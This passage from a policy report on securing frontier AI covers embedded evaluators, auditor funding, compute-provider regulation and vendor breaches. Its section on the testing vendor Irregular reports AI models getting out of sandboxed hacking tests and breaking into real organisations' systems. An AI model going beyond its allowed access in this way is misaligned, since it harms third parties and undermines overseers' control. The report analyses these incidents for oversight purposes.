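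Ball wants overseers to compete because nobody yet knows how best to oversee AI, and rivals could experiment, for example by using AI agents to monitor compliance. This is a good argument for competition over methods, such as continuous log monitoring or inspections. It is a weaker argument for competition over the minimum level of security, since developers could also compete to get that lowered. Ball's commission couldn't easily impose a common minimum because it would have no broad power to make rules.

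### Evaluators inside the companies

The fastest-moving form of distributed oversight is placing independent evaluators inside AI developers. It began in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to let evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it has been preparing to do this work itself, but the incident supports the argument.

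Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

METR's six-person team may not be able to examine much of Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that employee-level access means reading as many documents as an employee does, and that a team this small will spend most of its time keeping up. He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The METR team can still find problems in the areas it reaches,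 but outsiders shouldn't assume that the rest of the company is fine.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside groups, among them Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding.

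Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. A CNBC article, reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the case shows that outside evaluation can conflict with security, because a company that lets staff send secrets to anyone they consider an evaluator has poor security. A contract could settle much of this in advance by listing which evaluators may receive which information and protecting any employee who uses the agreed channel.

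Embedded evaluators can verify only what the developer lets them examine, and they can't enforce anything, though a developer that ended the arrangement would lose some public trust. METR and Apollo specialise in how models behave, and someone who can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers may not know whether an engineer could steal the weights. If the pledges are to cover security as well, each team will need people who have defended or attacked large networks.

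### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

Companies usually pay their own auditors, and the fake-shop experiment showed how badly this arrangement can work in the payment card industry. AI auditors face additional pressure because a developer that disliked a report could refuse them access to its next model.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also writes that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture is much too large to do so, but it could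 still lose a valuable partner if it wrote a harsh report.

Rules from financial auditing don't transfer easily to frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned equal fees from each, would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%. If there were 12 developers and each hired one auditor, only one firm could meet that limit, and it would have a monopoly. The paper suggests a higher limit, or auditors that also work for other kinds of companies.

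It would be better if the money didn't come from the audited company at all. The paper lists several alternatives:

- Insurers could pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares about losses up to the limit of its policy, which could be far below the harm from a stolen model.
- A regulator could run a common fund, which would require a regulator.
- Businesses that use AI in sensitive sectors could pay, though they would have to agree on how to share the bill.
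- The industry could pay a levy to an independent body.

The levy looks the most practical for security because a small one would be enough. Twelve AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would cost $12 million, or 0.06% of turnover for a single developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The paper doesn't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

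Changing who pays won't help much if the developer still chooses the auditor. SecureAI would let developers pick any accredited assessor, so lenient assessors would attract more business. The body that collected the levy could instead assign auditors and move them to a different company every few years. Developers could then no longer pick a firm that already knew their systems, so the first audit after each move would be slower. Where developers do keep the choice, the paper recommends standard contracts, public disclosure of ties between auditors and companies, and waiting periods before people move from one to the other.

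### What falls between the bodies, and what gets done twice

Adding more voluntary schemes is a poor substitute for making one compulsory, because the same developers may stay out of all of them. Suppose that a purchasing scheme, an industry certificate and a licensed overseer each attract half of the 12 developers. If each company's choices were unrelated, only one or two companies would stay out of all three. But a developer that cares about security will probably join all of them. In the worst case, the same six companies would join every scheme and the other six would join none, and a thief would need to steal from only one of those six.

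Gaps can also open inside a single company if one firm tests the network and another evaluates the model, but neither checks whether somebody has poisoned the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and see every specialist's findings, including those of any security testers the developer hired separately. It also suggests that lead auditors sign their reports personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

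The careful developers, meanwhile, would answer the same questions repeatedly. A company could have to describe its defences separately to a SecureAI assessor, a FASSO auditor, the auditor it hires under the White House accord, customers who want a SOC 2 report, and European officials.

Common standards would reduce duplicate audits. If a federal agency, an insurer and the European Commission all accepted an AAL-2 audit against the same security requirements, one audit could serve all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting several governments appoint members of the board that oversees auditors, so that each government has a reason to trust the results.

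Sharing one audit has its own risk. If the auditor missed a flaw, the report would mislead everyone who relied on it. The oversight body should have another team repeat some of the audits, starting with those that the most buyers and regulators use.

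## Who should set security requirements for compute providers?

A shared audit makes most sense at a compute provider, because several developers may keep their weights in the same data centre. But the developers with the most to lose there often can't insist on better security.

### Renting from an investor and a rival

Customers usually put pressure on a vendor by threatening to take their business elsewhere. A developer can replace a labelling firm fairly easily, but this threat is weaker against a compute provider, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and few companies have that many to rent.

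Cloud companies are often also partners, investors or competitors of the AI developers they supply. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, observed that the most advanced AI research was happening at the biggest cloud companies or in partnership with them. OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. All three cloud companies have also invested in the developers they supply, and Google builds models that compete with Anthropic's.

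A compute provider that has invested in a developer loses money if a thief takes the developer's weights, so it has a good reason to guard them. A provider that competes with the developer could learn a lot from watching how the developer uses its chips. This report has no evidence that any provider has done so, but a developer has to consider the possibility when deciding how much to let the provider see. A large cloud company also has more bargaining power, because it can easily do without one of its millions of customers, while the developer might have nowhere else to train its next model.

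### Who guards what in a rented cluster

Cloud contracts usually divide security duties by layer, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. In the typical division Heim and colleagues describe, the provider guards the building, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date, separates one customer's work from another's and runs the outer firewalls. The customer protects its own data, trains its staff and sets user permissions. Providers often supply tools, such as encrypted storage, but the customer has to use them properly.

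A third company complicates the division. Suppose that an imaginary developer rents 20,000 chips from a cloud company, which keeps them in a hall it leases from a property firm. The contracts might divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and doors | The property firm for the building, the cloud company for its own hall | A visitor plugs a device into a server |
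| Firmware, the software built into the hardware | The cloud company | An altered version copies data while the chips are using it |
| Network | The cloud company for cables and outer firewalls, the developer for rules on its own traffic | A large file leaves and nobody notices |
| Encryption keys | The developer, if it chose to hold them; otherwise the cloud company | Whoever takes the keys can read the stored weights |
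| Access to the weights | The developer | An employee who never needed access copies them |

A developer that holds the encryption keys still has to worry about the other rows of the table. Encryption protects weights in storage, but chips normally have to work on decrypted weights, and someone who controls the firmware might be able to read them then. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the machine's owner even during use, would reduce this risk.

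Suppose a technician who repairs the cooling system plugs a device into a server. The property firm checked his identity at the gate, as its lease required, and assumed the cloud company would watch him inside. The cloud company assumed the property firm had vetted him. The developer has no contract with the property firm and may never have heard of the technician's employer. This could happen even if all three companies kept to their contracts.

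Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that compute providers' usual security measures would probably stop opportunistic attackers, if customers also did their part, but not persistent, well-resourced experts. That is roughly the protection offered by RAND's two lowest security levels. Stronger protection has to come from a stricter contract or a law.

### Leaving it to the contract

The simplest policy, which the EU's AI Act follows, is to hold the developer responsible for the whole arrangement and let it negotiate security requirements with its compute providers. A smaller cloud company that wants a well-known customer might accept almost any terms.

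Bargaining works less well when several developers share a site. Suppose five developers share one, and better vetting and hardware limits on outgoing data would cost the provider $100 million. If the upgrade reduced each developer's expected losses by $30 million, it would be worth $150 million to the five together, but none would pay for it alone. The provider could solve this by making the upgrade and charging each developer $20 million more. Large cloud companies already spread the cost of security over many customers, and Heim and colleagues count this as one of those companies' strengths.

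But the provider can only charge customers for preventing losses they care about. If the same upgrade saved each developer $10 million and the public $300 million, the five developers together would pay at most $50 million, so the provider wouldn't build it. This is the problem of outside harm again, and a tougher negotiator can't fix it because nobody in the negotiation represents the public.

Governments can slightly strengthen customers' bargaining position with standard contract terms. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* describes a European Commission recommendation with model clauses for cloud contracts. The clauses are voluntary and mainly make it easier to switch providers and keep services running. A similar template for frontier AI could give the developer a right to inspect the data hall, advance notice of firmware changes and prompt warning of an intruder,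 though a provider could still refuse to sign it.

The government has more bargaining power when it is the customer. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, proposed that federal contracts require both AI and cloud companies to adopt good security practices for frontier models. This might work better on a cloud company with large federal sales than on a developer that could do without federal contracts. Fist and colleagues also wanted the government to track every data centre capable of efficiently training a frontier model and set minimum cybersecurity standards for it, whether or not its owner sold anything to the government.

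### Regulating providers directly

A law that binds compute providers applies regardless of who their customers are or how well those customers negotiate. Europe, Britain and Singapore have all moved toward such laws, though not mainly to protect model weights.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Who oversees them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Companies in 18 sectors, including cloud and data-centre firms | National authorities | Still not fully in French law |
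| DORA (EU) | Technology suppliers critical to finance | Three EU financial regulators | In force, with 19 suppliers named in November 2025 |
| Critical third parties (UK) | Technology suppliers critical to finance | Bank of England and two financial regulators | In force, with nine suppliers named |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Data centres above a size limit, cloud services and others | Ofcom for data centres | Still in Parliament |
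| Digital Infrastructure Bill (Singapore) | About two thirds of the country's 70 data centres | IMDA, the media and technology regulator | Passed in October 2026 |

#### NIS2 and the wait for national laws

NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. France is about two years late. ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that the National Assembly approved its version on 17 November by 464 votes to 64, and a joint committee of deputies and senators still had to agree on the final text.

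The French bill would require a company to raise an alert within 24 hours of a major incident, give details within 72 hours and deliver a final report within a month. For the most important companies, which the directive calls "essential entities", fines could reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law would also make supply chain security an explicit duty and require managers to approve and supervise the measures. In the example of the rented hall, a cloud company subject to the law could hardly leave responsibility for the technician entirely to its landlord.

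The law's weakness is its breadth. The government expects it to cover more than 18,000 companies, and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, will phase in its inspections over two years. Rules written for 18 sectors are unlikely to specify how fast data may leave the systems that store model weights, and an agency with so many companies to inspect may not have anyone who can judge whether a company's own limit is adequate.

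#### Suppliers that banks depend on

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets three EU financial regulators designate the technology companies that the financial system depends on and supervise them directly.

EU financial regulators combine the registers that banks and other financial firms keep of their technology contracts, and use a method set in law to identify which suppliers matter to the whole financial system. The regulators can then examine a chosen supplier's governance, risk management and resilience, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. In November 2025 they named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

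DORA's penalties are weak relative to its reach. Under Article 35, regulators can charge a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, each day for at most six months, if it withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it did about their recommendations. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion a year, that is about $2.7 million a day and $500 million in total, or half a percent of its annual turnover. The maximum French fine under NIS2 for the same company would be $2 billion. The daily payment also applies only to failures to cooperate, so a cooperative supplier with poor security wouldn't owe it.

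Britain has a similar scheme for "critical third parties", but the Treasury chooses the suppliers, generally on the regulators' advice. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the first four: units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. The suppliers have to run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others in November, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Banks are still responsible for managing their own suppliers.

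Both schemes exist to keep banks running. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 cloud outage that hit many financial firms at once. The British regulators can examine only the services a supplier provides to finance, so a data hall where Amazon trained Anthropic's models would be outside their authority, even if the same guards also protected a bank's servers next door.

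Financial regulators' method of choosing suppliers would transfer well to frontier AI. The registration forms in the hypothetical SAFE-AI regime would already show which data centres several developers share. Developers could also list sites that only store weights, with the names of the landlord and anyone else with access. Financial regulators pick suppliers that many firms depend on, but AI regulators would also need to cover sites that hold frontier weights from just one developer.

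#### The British bill

British data centres have counted as critical national infrastructure since 2024, but Freshfields' *UK plans major cyber security reforms* notes that no law has set minimum requirements for their cybersecurity. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set them. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gave 7 December as the date for the Lords' reply. Most of the bill's duties may not take effect until about 2028 because they depend on further regulations, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a website for compliance staff.

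The Bill would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures and answer to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to *UK Cyber Security Bill*, a blog post by the security software vendor Kiteworks.

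The government told a Commons committee that it had set the size limits to capture the data centres whose disruption would do the most damage (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)). That is sensible for outages but has little to do with theft. Any site that trains frontier models will be far above both limits, but a backup copy of the weights could be kept in a small server room below them. A rule about weights should therefore apply wherever they are stored or used.

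The reporting rules would help developers more. Providers would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and give details within 72 hours. An incident could count even if nothing had stopped working, so an intruder who quietly copied files could trigger a report. The provider would then have to warn customers the incident had probably harmed, including developers whose contracts didn't promise a warning.

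It is less clear which regulator each company would answer to. Cloud services report to the Information Commissioner, and a cloud company that runs its own data centres might also come under Ofcom. Microsoft has asked the government to prevent this duplication, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. In the rented hall, the property firm would report to one regulator and the cloud company to another, though the National Cyber Security Centre would see both reports. The developer, which knows best what was on the servers, might report to neither regulator.

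After the Hugging Face incident, the Lords also added a clause on AI that would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. In the opinion piece *Cyber security*, Miller, an executive whose company monitors its own AI agents, objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had, and that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

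### What a regulator can withhold

A few providers host much of the digital economy, so regulators can identify them easily but would have difficulty penalising them. Closing a poorly secured data centre could harm even more third parties than suspending a developer's service, because hospitals and banks might be using the same site. A fine may not deter a company that spends tens of billions on new data centres.

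Refusing a compute provider permission to expand would pressure it without cutting off its customers. Singapore's new licences could work this way. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the regulator can also fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore.

Britain is trying to use access to electricity to improve security at data centres. The Data Centre Covenant, which the government published on 28 October 2026, offers "strategic" data centres help getting to the front of the queue for grid connections if they pass five tests. One test includes sharing information with the National Cyber Security Centre and meeting cybersecurity standards above the usual baseline. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains that power is the main constraint on building in Britain, and that some projects face a wait until the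 2030s. A provider might accept a lot of inspections to avoid that wait. However, the government hasn't defined "strategic", and it will need another way to hold owners to their promises once their sites are connected.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a government could also tie security duties to a licence to buy specialised AI hardware. Because providers replace their chips every few years, this would give the government leverage for longer than a single grid connection would.

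### Could providers check their customers for the state?

Heim and colleagues also want governments to use providers as intermediaries. Banks already check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and compute providers could do something similar with AI developers. The paper proposes four functions:

| Function | What the provider would do | How feasible it looked in 2024 | What has happened since |
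|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect buildings, hardware and networks | Feasible against weaker attackers | New or pending duties in Europe, Britain and Singapore |
| Record keeping | Keep data on who uses how much computing power | Highly feasible, since providers need the data for billing | The US order behind it is gone |
| Verification | Check customers' identity, the type of work and its size | Probably feasible, except for details of code and data | No such duty in the laws described above |
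| Enforcement | Cut off customers that break the rules | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for one model | US officials have mostly acted on developers and chip exports directly |

The United States started on record keeping in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues hoped to extend this to American customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department's interim rule of November 2026, on Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad, addresses part of the same concern, since a provider presumably has to know who its customers are to obey it.

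The technical side of the proposal looks sound. Suppose that a provider rents out 20,000 chips, that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the customer keeps them 40% busy. The cluster then performs

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

and passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. The provider can work this out from its own records without looking at the customer's code. If the customer splits the job between two providers, though, each sees only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form, so that a regulator can add up the totals.

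#### What the provider would learn

A cloud company could use even simple totals of a rival's compute use to estimate when the rival's next model was likely to be ready and roughly how large it would be. Heim and colleagues would keep most records with the provider, which would share them when it found a violation or a regulator asked. This limits what the state learns, but a provider that competes with its customer would still have the records. It seems better for the provider to send the totals automatically to the regulator and keep them from its own AI staff.

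To check more detailed facts, such as whether a developer trained on dangerous biological data, a provider would have to look at the developer's code or data. Confidential computing might eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, a law requiring these checks would give a new group of people access to developers' secrets, which would make theft easier.

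#### An investor as enforcer

A provider that owns part of a developer would lose rental income and reduce the value of its own shares if it cut the developer off. A provider with a competing model and no shares might be too quick to act. Amazon's report about Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much influence a supplier's tip can have. Amazon may have been right to make the report, which went against at least one of its own interests because it had invested in Anthropic. But a provider with mixed motives shouldn't decide the penalty. Heim and colleagues recommend separating verification from enforcement, and a government could do that by deciding the penalty itself and having the provider only carry it out.

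#### Size is not security

The checks in the paper mostly concern what a customer is training and how much computing power it uses. A provider could prove that a model's training had passed 10²⁶ operations without knowing whether the developer's engineers shared passwords. The provider could probably help security most by watching for large, unexplained transfers out of the cluster, because it runs the network that a thief would have to use. The developer would have to tell the provider which transfers were normal.

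### When the developer owns the data centre

Some developers, including Meta and Google, build frontier models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them, so that a company couldn't avoid the duties by calling its use of the chips "internal". But the company would then be checking itself, which is self-regulation again.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies first notify the government about large data centres and frontier training runs. Auditors would then receive continuous, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Later, inspectors would visit to check whether anyone has tampered with the chips and whether the reports match what they find.

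One of the methods he mentions is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that the company hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work itself. If a company diverted a share s of its chips to a secret run and the auditor challenged n of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one would be

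1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are diverted, 100 challenges have about a 99% chance of detecting it, but the chance falls to 63% if only 1% are diverted. The challenges would miss any chips the company never registered, which is one reason to have people visit the building.

Belfield designed these audits to find secret training, so they wouldn't reveal that a spy had copied a model from a legal training run. But an inspector who is already in the data hall to count chips could also test the doors, ask for the visitor log and compare the firmware with an approved version. These checks would work the same way whether the developer owned the building, rented it or shared it with competitors, which is a strong argument for attaching the basic security rules to the site.

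Belfield's incentive for accepting oversight is access to chips, since only companies that accepted it could accumulate enough of the latest ones to train a frontier model. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites meant that frontier training no longer needed enormous clusters. Training across many sites would also give a thief more buildings to target.

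### Data centres abroad

Suppose an American developer stores its weights in a data centre in Singapore that an American cloud company operates. The Singaporean regulator licenses the building and wants to inspect it. The US government may forbid the developer to give foreigners access to the model, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. If the inspection gave the inspector access to the model, the company might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

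Dividing the work carefully would avoid most such conflicts. The inspector could check guards, doors, firmware records and network logs without access to the weights, while American officials dealt with the developer's own controls. But the two governments would have to agree in advance on this division and on which of them the company should call first if it found an intruder.

Britain's bill would raise the same issue, because it applies to foreign operators that serve the country. The government has also proposed limiting international information-sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If burglars broke into data centres in London and Singapore in the same week, British officials could warn American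 officials but might not be allowed to warn Singapore's.

Overlapping authority is better than none, because a provider that faces strict rules in one country can build in another. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on enough countries adopting it.

Belfield proposes introducing international oversight in stages. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would harmonise national rules and check whether countries applied them, eventually through trial inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would then restrict advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had certified. This would give countries a reason to let inspectors in, but its effectiveness would depend on whether the few countries that make the chips stayed united.

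He also explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training together at a small number of heavily guarded sites. This would settle who was responsible for the guards and the firmware, and governments could bring in their own counterintelligence staff. Spies would have fewer sites to attack, but those sites would hold the most valuable weights, and officials from several countries would have reason to be near them, perhaps giving spies more people to recruit.

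Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades. Financial regulators have made a much smaller start. In January 2026, British regulators signed a memorandum with their EU counterparts on jointly overseeing critical technology suppliers, as Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports. Both regimes cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the regulators can share what they learn about them. A similar agreement for data centres that hold frontier weights wouldn't need a new agency or a treaty. Two governments could begin by naming the sites they both care about and deciding who inspects each one.

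## Who should answer for the security of data vendors and testing vendors?

An inspector can visit a data centre and test its doors. Data vendors are harder to inspect because their contractors may work from home, and a testing vendor's riskiest equipment may be a simulated network that exists only on its servers. Four security failures since November 2025 involved vendors like these:

| Vendor | Its job | What it exposed | Who noticed | Who could act against it |
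|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Web analytics for OpenAI | Customers' names, email addresses and account numbers | Mixpanel | OpenAI; regulators, for the personal data |
| Mercor | Training data for several developers | Contractors' personal data, and perhaps developers' training methods | Mercor confirmed it; criminals published samples | Its customers; courts and regulators, for the personal data |
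| An unnamed contractor | Evaluation work for Anthropic | Access to Mythos Preview | Apparently someone who told a journalist | Anthropic |
| Irregular | Hacking tests for four developers | The systems of outside organisations | Anthropic, by reading its own logs | The four developers; courts, if victims sue |

### Mixpanel and the customer list

Mixpanel analysed how people used the website where companies manage their access to OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025 it noticed that an intruder had copied some of its data, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but took until 25 November to hand over the affected dataset. OpenAI told the public the next day.

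The intruder got no passwords, conversations or payment details. But a list of OpenAI's customers could help someone write convincing fake messages, and OpenAI warned those customers to expect some. OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel, began extra security reviews of its other vendors and promised stricter requirements for all vendors.

OpenAI might have prevented most of the harm by sending Mixpanel less data. An analytics firm can usually tell visitors apart by a random number, so it's unclear why Mixpanel needed their names and email addresses.

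### Mercor and its customers' secrets

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

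The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists source code, recorded interviews and identity documents among the files stolen from Mercor, which may include the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The developers also worried about their algorithmic secrets, because Mercor knew how they selected data and how they wanted contractors to label it. Nobody has publicly confirmed that these secrets leaked. If they did, the thieves learned how several rival developers train their models without having to break into any developer's own systems.

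Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims, which mainly concern how it handled workers' personal data. Even if the workers won, the verdict would do little to help a developer whose training methods had leaked, or people harmed by whoever used those methods.

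Investors hardly punished Mercor for the breach. By July, the company was telling investors it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and the valuation might have been higher without the breach. But other vendors would not conclude from Mercor's experience that weak security ruins a company.

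### How two vendors helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview

The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview belonged to a private online forum. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor doing evaluation work for Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor helped the users find the model.

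Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Bloomberg first reported the group's access two weeks later, when the group was still using the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment. The published accounts mention no alarm at Anthropic or the contractor before a journalist asked.

Anthropic had limited access to the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access anyway, and that a leak was bound to happen. He also claimed, without offering evidence, that China must already have the model.

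### Irregular's open connection

The testing vendor Irregular runs simulated networks in which developers' models try to hack fictional companies. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but some did and attacked real organisations, treating them as part of the exercise. This happened without anyone breaking into Irregular.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations. In the worst case, the test's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed them for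 about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing them. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Irregular told Google in late July. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google says it informed the companies and federal authorities, but that it told the public only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that the case didn't warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised its mistake.

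Responsibility for the failures at Anthropic is hard to divide. Irregular chose the fictional company's name and provided the network. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular normally checks whether such a name belongs to a real company. But Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, and its instructions didn't limit where they could look for the target. Anthropic blames the open internet connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says either could have caught it by reviewing logs more thoroughly.

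Outsiders harmed by a test shouldn't have to work out whether the developer or the testing vendor is responsible. A law could make the two companies jointly liable for the damage and leave them to divide the cost between themselves.

Government testers can also lose control of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, but didn't tell them explicitly how they could use it. It later counted 19 cases of models going beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity in about an hour. That is much faster than three months, although the institute knew its connection was open. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

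### Fifty vendors, some of them shared

A developer may rent from only a few compute providers, but it can easily have dozens of data and testing vendors. Suppose it has 50, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in any year. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

So the developer should expect a breach somewhere among its vendors in most years, even though each vendor would go 50 years between breaches on average. Many of these breaches would be minor, like Mixpanel's. The developer can't prevent them all, so what each vendor holds when it is breached matters a great deal.

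Sharing vendors leaves that 64% unchanged but increases the number of developers each breach exposes. Suppose there are five developers with 50 vendors each. If they share none, there are 250 vendors and about five breaches a year, each exposing one developer. If all five use the same 50 vendors, there is about one breach a year, and it exposes all five developers.

The shared vendor is also a better target, because a thief can get five companies' secrets in one break-in. If the extra attention from thieves raised each vendor's risk from 2% to 4%, a developer's chance of at least one breach would rise to 87%.

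On the other hand, a regulator would watch 50 companies instead of 250, and each vendor could spread the cost of better security over five customers. One customer's discovery can also help the others. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later.

Real breaches aren't independent, though. The malicious code in LiteLLM reached thousands of companies at once. Suppose all 50 vendors used the same library and an attacker could get in only through it. If the library had a 2% chance of being corrupted, the developer would have a 2% chance of any breach, but that breach would hit all 50 vendors. The Mythos case suggests another link between breaches, since information stolen from one vendor made it easier to exploit access at a second.

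Most small vendors depend heavily on the developers they serve. Unlike a cloud company, a labelling firm with five customers can't easily lose one, so a developer can insist on inspections and strict terms. A developer has less leverage over a vendor with scarce skills or an unusually large workforce, such as Irregular or Mercor.

The workforce is a security risk. Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor doesn't tell them whose models they are training and often ends their contracts without warning. Hiding the developer's name protects its plans, but a contractor who spots a leak then can't alert the developer. People who expect to lose their jobs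 at any moment also have little reason to make an extra effort for either company.

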